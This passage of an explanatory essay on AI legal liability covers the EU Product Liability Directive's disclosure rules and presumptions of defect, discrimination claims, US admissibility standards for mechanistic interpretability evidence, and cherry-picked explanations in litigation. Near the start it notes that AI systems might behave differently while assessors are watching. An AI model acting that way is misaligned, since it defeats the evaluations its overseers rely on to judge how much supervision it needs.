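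Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has validated the test and that systems might behave differently while assessors are watching. The test is better suited to deciding how much supervision a system needs than to deciding who is liable. A high score before deployment could still matter in court, because it would show that the deployer had notice of how independently the system could act.

### When the claimant can't prove the defect

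Hilbert also recommends helping claimants who can't see inside a model. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume it was defective unless the company proved otherwise. The European Union is about to introduce a more limited version of this rule. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

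Suppose an app uses a neural network to set insulin doses, and a patient goes to hospital after an overdose. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form.

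This could cover existing test results, complaints and internal reports on the network's features. The directive's preamble says the manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. It probably wouldn't have to run new experiments on the network, so a manufacturer that had never studied the network's internals would have no mechanistic findings to disclose.

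The court must presume that the app was defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use. If there is a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

A further presumption covers cases that remain too hard to prove after disclosure. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

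- The patient faces excessive difficulties in proving it, especially because of technical or scientific complexity.
- She shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

According to the preamble, someone making a claim about an AI system doesn't have to explain how its characteristics make the case hard to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by replaying her data through the same version of the app and showing that it recommended a safe dose and that the pump was at fault.

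Under these rules the patient can win without anyone explaining the network, which supports the records view. Mechanistic evidence may become more useful to manufacturers, who will want to show that a network didn't do what the court has presumed. Like anyone else, they will find it hard to prove that something is absent from the network.

The directive also gives manufacturers less to gain from not looking for defects. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so as published interpretability methods improve, fewer defects will count as undiscoverable, even for companies that don't use those methods.

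But the directive won't help the refused loan applicant. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, and its preamble excludes purely financial loss and discrimination as grounds for a claim. Hugging Face couldn't use it either, because only individuals can claim. The European Commission proposed similar help for people who have to prove fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

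EU equality law gives the applicant a better tool. Under a 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services, the bank has to prove that there was no discrimination if she establishes facts from which a court may presume it. A good set of paired letters might establish those facts, and the bank would then have to find an expert.

### Whether a judge would admit the evidence

No court appears to have admitted, excluded or weighed mechanistic evidence about a neural network in a reported judgment. In US federal courts, the main obstacle to admitting it would be Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

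The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993 lists factors that a judge may consider. Current mechanistic methods have a mixed record on them.

| Factor | Mechanistic evidence today |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes for open models, but for closed models only with the developer's permission or a court order |
| Does it have a known error rate? | Not for explaining individual decisions |
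| Do standards govern its use? | Researchers have proposed some, but results still depend on the analyst's choices |
| Have other experts reviewed it? | Partly, though much of the best-known work comes from the developers themselves |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | As a source of hypotheses, yes, but less so as proof of what caused a decision |

A judge would probably exclude an expert who relied on a single attribution graph, because the expert couldn't say how often such graphs are wrong about decisions like this one. An expert would have a better chance with a narrower claim, such as that replacing this inference with a neutral value reversed the refusal in 400 of 1,000 runs, that similar changes to other features did not, and that a second laboratory got the same result. The other side can repeat that experiment, and the judge can admit one well-tested finding without accepting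 a whole field.

The California lawsuit is in state court, where a new scientific technique is admissible only if the relevant scientists generally accept it. This test may be harder for mechanistic methods to meet than the federal one. California judges can also exclude expert opinions that are too speculative. These rules could be a problem for METR's labels. To rely on the figure of 97 agents out of 100, the state would need an expert who could show that GPT-5.6 Sol labels motives accurately, and METR hasn't shown this.

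Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Even if the rule gets every approval it needs, it can't take effect before December 2027.

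Rule 707 would change little for an engineer who testifies about an experiment, since Rule 702 already applies. It would matter if a bank gave the court a description of its model's internal activity, written by another model, without an expert to testify about it. *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, illustrates the danger. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a financial calculation. The judge entered a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers.

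### When one side chooses the explanation

Even an admissible explanation may have been chosen because it favours one party. Several explanations can fit one refusal, so a bank in a dispute with an applicant can choose the one that suits it without saying anything provably false. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes methods such as SHAP and counterfactuals unsuitable for most legal purposes, and conclude that the law can often achieve its aims better in other ways.

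Their argument applies only partly to mechanistic evidence, because a claim about a mechanism predicts what will happen when someone changes it, and an opposing expert can check. But the analyst still has choices to make, such as what counts as a neutral value. Suppose a bank's expert has 20 defensible ways to run the analysis, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the network. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one analysis would clear it is:

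*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%*

In practice the errors would overlap and the chance would be lower, but the court would see only the analysis the bank chose to present.

Courts can deal with this in ways that an applicant reading a letter at home cannot. A judge could make both experts agree on the method before either sees a result, require them to report every analysis they ran, or appoint a neutral expert, as the Vienna court did in the phone contract case. The opposing expert also needs access to the model. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered a company to let a murder defendant's experts examine, under a protective order, the source code of software that had linked him to DNA evidence. A court could order access to a network's weights in the same way.

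Bordt and colleagues' objection is much weaker when both sides have equal access and an agreed method. The remaining problem is cost. Two expert teams could easily spend more than an ordinary loan is worth, so few applicants would sue alone. A collective claim would let thousands of people share one examination of the network, though each might still have to show that her gender affected the outcome of her own application.
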